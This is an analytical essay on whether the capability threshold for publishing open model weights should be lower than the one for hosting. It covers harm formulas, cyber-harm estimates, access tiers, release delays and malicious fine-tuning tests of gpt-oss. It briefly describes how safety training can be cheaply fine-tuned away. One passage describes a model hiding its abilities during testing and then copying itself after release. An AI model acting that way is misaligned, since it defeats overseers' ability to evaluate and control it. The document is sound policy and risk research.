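The most important missing number is the share of attempted misuse that hosted safeguards prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI can count the accounts and networks they ban, but not those they miss. A rise in bans could mean that misuse has grown or that detection has improved. Bengio and colleagues note that even for well-documented harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

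Companies also can't see the people who never try to misuse their hosted models. Some would-be attackers presumably stay away because they expect the company to keep records, and others give up after the first refusal. The safeguards worked in both cases, though some of these people will have moved to an open model. Working out how much harm the safeguards prevented would require knowing what each of them did next.

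Test results don't establish how much risk hosted safeguards remove. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answers can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to combine such tests with expert estimates of how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. The resulting risk models can show which assumptions matter most, but the estimates of attackers are still judgements.

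A developer could measure part of its detection rate by having testers misuse the service from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and recording how many the team catches and how long that takes. If the team caught 60 of 100 such accounts, that would suggest the developer's ban figures leave out roughly 40% of similar misuse. The test would be less informative about state-backed groups, because their behaviour is harder to imitate.

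## How does the argument for a lower open-release threshold work?

Nobody knows what share of misuse hosted safeguards prevent, but the argument for a lower open-release threshold only needs that share to be above zero. Its size affects how far apart the two thresholds should be. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer should accept the same residual risk whether it hosts a model or publishes the weights.
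2. Hosted safeguards remove some of the risk.
3. A published model doesn't have those safeguards.
4. Without safeguards, a more capable model carries more risk.

If all four are true, a published model reaches the accepted level of risk at a lower capability than a hosted one, so its threshold should be lower.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, comes to the same conclusion. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models and would gain from a looser rule, so its agreement counts for more than that of a company that only hosts. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which is on the other side of the debate, also supports the second premise. It accepts that the access restrictions and filters of OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower risk.

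### Why accept the same risk?

The first premise is a judgement about how much harm people should have to tolerate. An attack on a hospital does the same harm whether the attacker used an API or a downloaded copy of the model, which is a reason to hold both kinds of release to the same limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how to turn such a limit into a capability threshold. A developer or regulator first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold where the risk would exceed the limit. Other industries already have such limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues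 want AI risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

A rival rule requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a developer must keep reducing a risk, even one within the limit, until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would far outweigh the benefit. This could restrict open weights more than a shared limit would. Even if a published model would stay within the limit, hosting it instead would reduce the risk further, so the developer would have to show that the benefits lost by hosting far outweigh that reduction.

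### How large is the gap?

Let H(c) be the expected yearly harm from an unprotected model of capability c, and let T be the yearly harm the developer tolerates. If hosted safeguards remove a share e of the harm, the hosted threshold is the capability at which

(1 − e) × H(c) = T

Publishing the weights removes the safeguards and may add harm of its own, because people can modify the model and make unlimited copies. Let m be the factor by which this multiplies the harm, with m = 1 meaning no extra harm. The open-release threshold is the capability at which

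m × H(c) = T

At the hosted threshold, H(c) is T/(1 − e). At the open-release threshold it is T/m, which is smaller by a factor of m/(1 − e). If harm doubles with each step of capability, the gap is the number of doublings in that factor:

gap = log₂(m / (1 − e)) steps

The values below are illustrative.

| Share removed by hosted safeguards (e) | Extra harm from publication (m) | m / (1 − e) | Gap in steps |
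|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two thresholds are the same in the last row, where hosted safeguards prevent no harm and publication adds none. If publication still doubles the harm, the open-release threshold is lower even when the safeguards are useless. The tolerated harm T doesn't appear in the formula, so a stricter developer lowers both thresholds by the same number of steps.

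The hypothetical developer with the 100-point scale also fits this formula. Its e is 0.875. If users strip the refusals from downloaded copies, m is 1, so the gap is three doublings, or 30 points.

Since e appears only in the first equation, weak hosted safeguards lower only the hosted threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that hosted models can be open to the same tampering as published ones. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. This objection is a good reason to set a lower threshold for hosted models that customers can fine-tune than for those they can only prompt.

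Letting users fine-tune a model is a weaker reason to publish the weights of more capable models when the developer can offer hosted fine-tuning instead. Thinking Machines, an AI company that both publishes weights and sells hosted fine-tuning, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that hosted fine-tuning is riskier than prompting alone but less risky than publishing the weights.

### How much harm does publication add?

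Some of the harm that publication adds may come through other companies' models. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their providers watch for probing. A developer that counted only attacks made with its own model would therefore set m too low.

The formula could also set m too high, because it treats a published model as having no protection at all. The model still has its trained refusals, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many users won't have the skill or the motive to remove them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model, which assumes that removable safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but that sophisticated attackers get past them. If the refusals that survive publication halved the total harm, m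 would be 0.5. With e at 0.9, the gap would then be 2.3 steps instead of 3.3.

Whether refusals keep working depends on how easily one person's modified copy reaches others. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Someone in a more capable group can remove the safeguards and post a model that no longer refuses, which ordinary users can then download. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the hardware and expertise these models require. Refusals may therefore keep working for longer in those models.

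A developer must also avoid counting the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. If a developer has already tested a fine-tuned version with its refusals removed, the capability score c includes some of what modification adds. The developer should then leave that part out of m, which would still cover unlimited copying and the larger number of people who can misuse the model.

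### What if harm doesn't rise steadily?

The formula assumes that harm doubles with every step. If harm quadrupled instead, the same safeguards would offset half as many steps, and if it less than doubled, they would offset more.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that yearly harm rises slowly with a model's cyber ability, which they measure by how often it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. For public API access, they estimate about $49.9 billion in yearly harm from a model that never completes the attack, $55.9 billion from one that succeeds in two of ten attempts, and $67.9 billion from one that succeeds in six. Their estimates for published weights are twice as high, so the weakest model would do more harm if published, about $100 billion, than the strongest would if hosted. A developer willing to accept up to $70 billion in yearly harm could host all three and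 publish none. These totals depend on the paper's assumptions, and most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, which its calculation doesn't tie to success in the simulated attack.

A sudden jump in harm has the opposite effect and can make the thresholds coincide. Suppose a developer tolerates 16 units of harm a year, e is 0.9 and m is 2. Below a certain capability, an unprotected model causes 5 units of harm, so a published one causes 10, which is acceptable. Above it, an unprotected model causes 1,000 units, and even a hosted one causes 100, so the developer should neither host nor publish a model past that point. If harm jumped only to 100 units, a hosted model would cause 10 and the developer could keep hosting. The thresholds coincide at a jump only if harm rises by more than a factor of m/(1 − e), which is 20 here.

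A model's first complete network attack doesn't seem to be such a jump. No model managed one before 2026, and Anterola and colleagues treat it as a change of regime, but their harm estimate grows by only 36% between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds six times in ten, far less than a factor of 20.

Biology could produce a larger jump, because making a weapon involves several stages and one failure can ruin the attempt. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of two stages and a 1% chance at the third. Help with the first two would barely change the overall chance of success, but a model that raised the third to 50% would make success 50 times as likely. That would be enough to put the open-release and hosted thresholds at about the same capability level, if the tolerated harm lay in the right range.

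### What if safeguards weaken as models improve?

The formula also assumes that e stays constant as capability rises. Suppose hosted safeguards remove 90% of the harm at the capability where an unprotected model would just reach the limit, and 10 percentage points less with each further step. The hosted threshold then sits about 1.8 steps above that point instead of 3.3. With m at 2, the gap to the open-release threshold falls from 4.3 steps to 2.8.

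Tse and colleagues cite research that compared models with intact safeguards to versions with the safeguards removed. The difference in dangerous capability grew with model size. But the formula depends on the share of dangerous capability that safeguards remove, and this finding doesn't settle how that share changes as models grow. The difference could grow even if the share stayed constant: 80% of 10 units is 8, and 80% of 100 is 80.

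### What if the danger starts inside the company?

An AI system that acts against its developer's intentions could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Neither filtering a public service nor keeping the weights private would prevent that. If a model is too dangerous to run even internally, the developer should neither host nor publish it.

An internal limit caps both thresholds. If a developer could otherwise publish models up to 60 and host them up to 80, an internal limit of 70 would cut the gap from 20 points to 10, and a limit of 60 or below would remove it. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated AI research works this way. A company crosses it when its models improve at five times the earlier rate over at least three months, however it releases them.

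Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in his 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that open release will probably be harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by about half or can survive and copy themselves without help. One reader described a more specific danger, in which a model hides its abilities during the company's tests, the company publishes it, and it then spreads on its own. The company could shut down a hosted model that did this if it noticed in time and the model hadn't already copied itself elsewhere.

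### What if open weights bring larger benefits?

Koessler and colleagues consider benefits when a developer or regulator chooses how much risk to accept. Someone who thinks open weights are more beneficial than hosting may therefore reject the first premise and accept more harm from open release. If they accept b times as much harm, the gap becomes log₂(m / (b × (1 − e))). With e at 0.5 and m at 1, the gap is zero if they accept twice the harm, but with e at 0.9 and m at 2, they would have to accept 20 times the harm.

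Greenblatt accepts much more harm from open release, up to a point. He estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than hosting them behind good safeguards. He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh this harm, mainly because open weights help outside researchers work on preventing an AI takeover, which he considers roughly 30% likely. He doesn't campaign for such releases, and he would still stop publishing at a higher level of capability, so his disagreement with the argument is about where the open-release threshold belongs.

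Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", since two equally capable models can differ in whom their release would help. He compared hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, and two kinds of immediate open release under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model hosted was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. His choice of ranges heavily affects these percentages, but they show how much the best option depends on the amount of opportunistic misuse that publication would allow.

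### The same result from a single trigger

A policy can produce a lower open-release threshold without anyone estimating e or m. Suppose it sets one capability trigger for all models and requires safeguards above it. If those safeguards work only on the developer's servers, the developer can host a model above the trigger but can't release its weights. The trigger is then the open-release threshold, and the hosted threshold is the higher capability level at which the safeguards stop being sufficient.

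Tse and colleagues' framework contains this mechanism as well. It sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with standard precautions. The risk has to be acceptable even for versions that someone has modified to be harmful.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model or giving access to vetted researchers while it considers publication.
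- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

For the yellow zone, the general framework on which they build relies on identity checks, API filters, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. A developer loses all of these safeguards when it publishes the weights.

This approach is easier to apply because the developer only has to find out whether a model has passed the trigger. But whether an open release can comply depends on how the policy describes the safeguards. No public download can meet a requirement for identity checks, but if the policy requires risk to fall below a certain level, a developer can try to comply with protections built into the weights.

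Caution under this approach also restricts developers more when they want to publish a model. Companies have treated models as having passed a trigger because they couldn't rule out that they had. If such a model turns out to be harmless, a company that hosts it has added some unnecessary filters, while a company that meant to publish it has held back the whole release.

### What changes after publication?

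A developer tests a model at one point in time, but people go on using a published model for years. In that time they can train it further, connect it to better tools and give it more computing power. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original is therefore weak evidence of how safe its modified versions are, and that these versions differ more from the original with each round of changes.

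Weights can become more useful to an attacker even if nobody changes them. Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59% better on the simulated network attack when testers let them process 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers can afford to process that many tokens.

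Hosted models improve with new tools too, but their developers can test them again and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later improvements before release. If it expects them to add one step of capability, it should set the open-release threshold one step lower, widening the gap from 4.3 steps to 5.3. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a safety margin for similar reasons, especially for models that developers intend to publish. They would set limits at roughly the level of "substantial" harm, before it becomes "severe", and they expect thresholds to need changing as fine-tuning becomes more affordable.

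If a developer releases a model's weights with too little margin for error, it can't take them back, because open weights have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it. This gives a developer a reason to wait when it is unsure.

Suppose a developer tolerates 16 units of harm a year and thinks releasing a model's weights is equally likely to cause 4 or 40. The expected harm is 22, so the developer shouldn't release them yet. If it hosts the model for a year and learns that the true figure is 4, it can release the weights then. If the figure is 40, it has avoided a mistake it couldn't have reversed. A year of hosting may not reveal the true figure, though, because customers of a hosted model can't do everything that people with the weights can. Society's defences may also improve during the wait, and Thinking Machines argues that this could make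 a model held back today safe enough to release.

Delaying release can also hurt defenders. In Commey's analysis, well-funded attackers may find a substitute while the model is withheld, and defenders with fewer resources may have to go without. Thinking Machines, which favours releasing models in stages, wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn from one model is still useful against the next.

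## How much lower should the open-release threshold be?

The gap between the two thresholds depends on how much harm hosted safeguards prevent and how much more harm publication causes, and nobody has measured either for a real model. Several groups have proposed ways to set an open-release threshold, but they use different units. One paper estimates the gap in dollars of yearly harm. Other proposals sort models into tiers, keep a margin below the ability of human experts, compare a new model with an existing one, or require developers to wait before they publish.

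### Dollars of yearly harm

Anterola and colleagues offer the most detailed numbers, though only for cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a yearly total of $80 billion.

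They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through an API. For phishing, they assume 16 million extra attempts with a 12% success rate, which would add $19.2 billion in harm. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, $4 million in harm per success, and a 60% success rate, which is Mythos Preview's rate on the simulated network attack. That would add $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that the model would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

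Finally, they adjust this figure for the way the developer releases the model, using the exposure scalar as a multiplier.

| Type of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

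Some multipliers vary with the attacker. The multiplier is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, because vetting excludes almost all of them, and 0.09 for state agents, who can pose as legitimate customers.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53. Since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about that share of what a public API allows. Only vetted access and internal use meet that target. The comparison is rough because the SB 53 threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total of mostly small ones.

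The multipliers are only illustrative. Anterola and colleagues cite no source for them and describe them as targets for an audit to check. They are more confident that the total for a public API would exceed $1 billion, because it does even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. Their calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, fraud and common malware, the public API total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

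A $1 billion limit doesn't help a developer find the capability at which publishing becomes too dangerous, because even a model that never completes the simulated attack far exceeds it. Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate on the simulated attack is clearly above zero, however the developer releases it. If the only adequate safeguards run on the developer's servers, this threshold also becomes the open-release threshold.

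### Is the larger gap between vetted and public access?

In these estimates, publishing a model's weights causes twice as much harm as hosting it for everyone, and hosting it for everyone causes about 200 times as much harm as hosting it only for vetted users. If the estimates are right, who can use a hosted model is a bigger concern than whether its weights are public.

That conclusion depends on how well the public API is protected. The public API estimate doesn't count any benefit from safety filters, and in the version that includes them, filters remove only about 42% of the harm. The table below shows what happens if public safeguards work better while the estimates for open weights and vetted access stay the same.

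| Harm removed by public safeguards | Added harm, public hosting | Publishing compared with public hosting | Public hosting compared with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion | 2 times as much | 212 times as much |
| 42% | $39.3 billion | 3.5 times | 123 times |
| 90% | $6.8 billion | 20 times | 21 times |
| 99% | $0.7 billion | 200 times | 2 times |

At 90%, the two gaps are about equal. At 99%, the gap between hosting and publishing is larger, and public hosting falls below the $1 billion limit.

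It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Testers have found ways around even well-defended models, which makes 99% unlikely against skilled attackers. But almost three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from less skilled criminals, who should find safeguards harder to defeat. Filters may still miss many of their requests, because asking for a phishing email can look like asking for an ordinary one.

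The estimate for vetted access may also be too low. About half of its $0.32 billion comes from criminals who extort large companies or steal their data, on the assumption that vetting leaves them with 0.9% of the exposure they would have through a public API. If they kept 5%, perhaps by using stolen credentials, this estimate would exceed $1 billion too.

### Tiers of access

In a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, Özcan and colleagues recommend several levels of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. They expect that developers could still publish most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists can obtain health data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can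 experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Until someone sets them, the proposal describes the kinds of access that should exist but doesn't determine which models belong in each. A credentialed download is much riskier than a sandbox, because a single leaked copy would have the same effect as publication.

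Toh and Jain are more specific about how to place a model. Their scheme has three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning, contains models with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may download them.
- Tier 2, for research and development, contains substantially more capable models that are still below the frontier. Developers may publish the weaker ones, but the stronger ones may require registration, identity checks and monitoring.
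- Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier. Vetted organisations can use them, but developers may not publish their weights.

A regulator would rate each model's capability, autonomy, intended field, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. A moderately capable model could therefore end up in Tier 3 because it can act for long periods without supervision, and a developer couldn't move a highly capable model to a lower tier by calling it educational.

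The safety rating makes this scheme stricter than the tier descriptions suggest. If testers have shown that users can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence. Since trained refusals are easy to remove, few Tier 2 models would qualify for open release.

The boundary of Tier 3 is harder to define. Toh and Jain place it near the frontier, which rises with each new generation of models, but they also want tests of dangerous capabilities to decide it. A stronger model's arrival doesn't make an older model less dangerous. A model in Tier 3 today could therefore be eligible for publication in two years under a definition based on the frontier, but not under one based on danger. Toh and Jain's curves relating capability to access are illustrative, so they can't establish where the boundary should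 be.

Tse and colleagues, who use three zones, also leave the size of the gap to judgment. They ask developers to consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning and how well society could cope with the harm. Better DNA screening or faster software patching could therefore raise the open-release threshold without any change to the model. They recommend outside audits for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models and simpler tests for one well below them.

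### A margin below dangerous ability

A developer can also set the threshold well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Raman and colleagues recommend such a safety margin for open-weight models, and give the example of a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They would consider setting a firm limit earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because society can patch software faster than it can build physical defences.

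METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers well behind the leading companies, applies a similar margin to every model, whether hosted or published. Under this policy, a developer can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- Its general abilities are below those of the best models of early 2024.
- It scores substantially lower than those models and human experts on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. METR calls the cut-off scores "pre-hazard thresholds".
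- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer has to test it directly for dangerous abilities and add protections where the results show they are needed. The model may still be harmless. The cut-offs are low because they are only a rough guide to danger, and a developer would rather examine a harmless model closely than overlook a dangerous one.

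The policy has no separate rule for open weights, but its approach suits them because if a model is too weak to need safeguards, it doesn't matter that releasing its weights removes them.

METR lets each developer set the cut-off scores but lists results for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%. If a developer took "halfway to expert level" to mean half the expert score, the cut-offs would be 39.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4o exceeds both, so this rule would have barred the open release of a model that OpenAI offered to the public in 2024. However, half the expert score doesn't quite mean half the expert's ability, because guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test.

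The margin could instead depend on how uncertain the test results are. Suppose a developer won't accept a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than 10 percentage points. Testers estimate an increase of 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The estimate is below the limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues describe both the estimate and the upper end as possible standards. A developer could use the estimate for hosting, where it can correct a mistake, and the upper end for open release. The gap between the thresholds would then shrink as tests became more precise.

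### Distance from other models

A rule can also name an existing model as the limit. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, predicted a ban or indefinite delay for open-weight models clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, though it considers such a ban a big mistake. Applying this kind of rule doesn't require an estimate of harm, but people have to agree on how to compare models, since a new model could be weaker than GPT-5.5 at biology and stronger at hacking.

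A rule that always names the same model keeps the threshold fixed, while a rule that keeps open-weight models, say, six months behind the best closed one raises the threshold as the frontier advances. An AI Frontiers article opposes holding open models back, but it also says that people understand the risks of models behind the frontier better than the risks of those at it, which is a reason to keep some distance. A developer that releases its weights later can learn from other companies' experience of hosting similar models.

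But a model's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If the best closed models become able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the rule will allow developers to publish equally capable models six months later. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's decision to publish its gpt-oss models after finding them no more dangerous than others already available. The baseline for that comparison shifts as new models are released, and the comparison had no external oversight.

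### A fixed delay

A developer could host each model for a set period and then publish its weights. Security researchers already use a similar delay. When they find a software flaw, they usually give the maker 90 days to fix it, sometimes with 30 more, before they make it public.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, apply this idea to AI models that can find software flaws. They argue that developers' frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when. In their mathematical model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker can also study the shipped patch to work out what the flaw was.

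Defenders get ahead of attackers by having a better AI model first. If both sides receive it at the same time, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, and if neither receives it, the defender gains nothing. For example, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. Landolt and colleagues found that a period of early access for defenders gave the best result for both defenders and developers across the range of assumptions they tried. Those assumptions came from a panel of language models that estimated how much each side would gain from AI.

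This is mainly an argument for delaying public access of any kind. Once anyone can sign up for a hosted model, attackers can use it too, and defenders lose their exclusive access. Waiting another six months to publish the weights then helps only against attackers whom the hosted model's safeguards stop.

#### How long should the delay be?

Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access has protection in place before the developer publishes the model and before well-resourced attackers find a substitute. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the delay in years, the chance is

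μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

In his baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about 13 (λ = 0.95). The formula then gives these results:

| Delay before publication | Chance that a defender finishes in time |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| 1.72 years | 72% |

The last row shows the best delay in Commey's full model, which also counts the benefits of open weights and the cost of waiting. He doesn't recommend it as a target, partly because it is close to the two-year cap he set on delays. A delay was the best policy in 31.3% of his 2,048 combinations of assumptions, while immediate open release with trained safeguards was best in 43.6%.

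A long delay may not help much if defenders are slow. If they need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay gives a defender only an 11% chance of finishing in time, and waiting longer barely helps. Commey therefore wants developers to make publication depend on results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise install them.

The value of a delay also depends on which defenders get early access. CEPS (2026), a European policy institute, estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months and describes this lag as a chance for defenders to prepare. It notes that early access to Mythos Preview went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A small hospital gets little from a delay if neither it nor the people who maintain its software can use the model.

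Actual delays before weight release have varied widely. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it began hosting the model. Meta released Llama 3.1's weights on the day it announced the model, as DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

The appropriate delay may depend on the danger. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusals can prevent biological misuse while hindering defenders less. Refusals could therefore justify a shorter delay before hosting a model with biological abilities, but not before publishing its weights, because users can then remove the refusals.

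### One model under eight rules

Suppose a developer has offered a hosted model to the public for four months and now wants to publish the weights. The model completes the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, the same result as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The developer left much of the biology out of the training data, and the model scores 50% on ProtocolQA. It can carry out long tasks but pauses for a person's approval at each stage. Anyone with the weights could cheaply remove the model's refusals.

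| Rule | Host it for the public? | Publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Added cyber harm of at most $1 billion a year | No: $55.9 billion | No: $111.8 billion |
| Stronger safeguards if it can complete the network attack | Yes, with those safeguards | Only if adequate safeguards survive publication |
| Toh and Jain's three tiers | Yes, probably with registration | Probably not, because users can remove its refusals |
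| At most half the expert score on ProtocolQA | Rule doesn't cover hosting | No: 50% is above 39.5% |
| METR's sample policy | After closer testing | After closer testing |
| No more capable at hacking than GPT-5.5 | Rule doesn't cover hosting | Yes |
| 90-day delay after hosting begins | Yes | Yes |
| Six-month delay after hosting begins | Yes | In two months |

The developer could publish the model today under two of these rules and would have to wait two months under another. Under the $1 billion limit, it could not publish the model and would also have to shut down its public service.

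The rules also respond to different changes. If the developer removed more biology from the training data and the ProtocolQA score fell to 35%, the biology rule would permit open release, but the cyber estimate wouldn't change. If the developer instead waited a year without improving anything, both delay rules would permit publication and the other results would stay the same.

A developer could combine a capability limit on which models it ever publishes with a delay before publishing those under the limit. With a delay alone, it could eventually publish every model, including one that could help a novice start a pandemic.

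### What is measured and what is judged?

The test scores are measurements, though some are imprecise. When a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so a developer would need many more attempts to show that one model is better than another at the simulated attack. The expert scores that METR lists are also measurements, but setting the threshold at half of them, or at any other fraction, is a judgment about how much room to leave for error.

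The $500 billion estimate of cybercrime draws on victim surveys and security spending. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide it among ten kinds of attack, making the parts add up to the total. They also chose how many extra attempts to attribute to AI and what multiplier to use for each type of release. The $1 billion limit comes from a law, but they chose to apply it to a year's total.

A developer can measure a delay exactly, but its value depends on how quickly attackers find a substitute and how quickly defenders put protections in place. Commey lists both among the unmeasured quantities. The tier proposals rely on regulators or safety institutes to set boundaries that don't exist yet.

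Anterola and colleagues want auditors to measure how often false identities pass a developer's checks, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often attackers take over customers' accounts. These measurements would replace the guessed multipliers for vetted access and filtered APIs. The multiplier of 2 for open weights would be harder to replace, because no company can see everything people do with their copies. Researchers would have to estimate it from attacks in which investigators can tell which model the attacker used.

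## How should a model be tested before its weights are released?

Most of these rules depend on test results, and a developer needs different tests for hosting a model than for releasing its weights. Before hosting a model, the developer can test the service that customers will use, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. AISI does this when it measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Users can remove these protections from a downloaded copy, so a developer that plans to release the weights also has to test what an altered version could do.

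Developers of open-weight models have often reported only how many unsafe requests the released version refuses. This can miss what the model is able to do after further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on written questions about making biological threats. The version trained to refuse scored zero because it wouldn't answer. After they trained it further, it beat their estimate of expert performance, about 20%.

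Tse and colleagues explain that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model could do, so they consider it necessary to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before open release. Developers should also account for other changes users make, such as compressing a model or merging it with another. DeepSeek plans to test without server-side filters, which covers part of this, but the model still has its trained refusals.

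### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the trainer rewards the desired ones, in this case those that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. The researchers then trained one version to be better at biology and another to be better at hacking.

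Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist training data and could spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

#### Biology

OpenAI trained the biology version of gpt-oss to search the web while it worked, because the company's earlier models had done much better on biology tests with a browser. It also collected public and internal sets of biology questions. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore used o3, one of its hosted models, to put errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

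OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, so o3 served as a baseline. The other baselines were the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
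| ProtocolQA: finding errors in protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response: written questions on making biological threats | About 20% | Lower | About equal to all three |
| TroubleshootingBench: explaining failed experiments, using protocols that aren't online | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Lower | Clearly higher |

(The ProtocolQA baseline is lower than the 79% that METR lists because OpenAI asked for short written answers instead of offering choices.)

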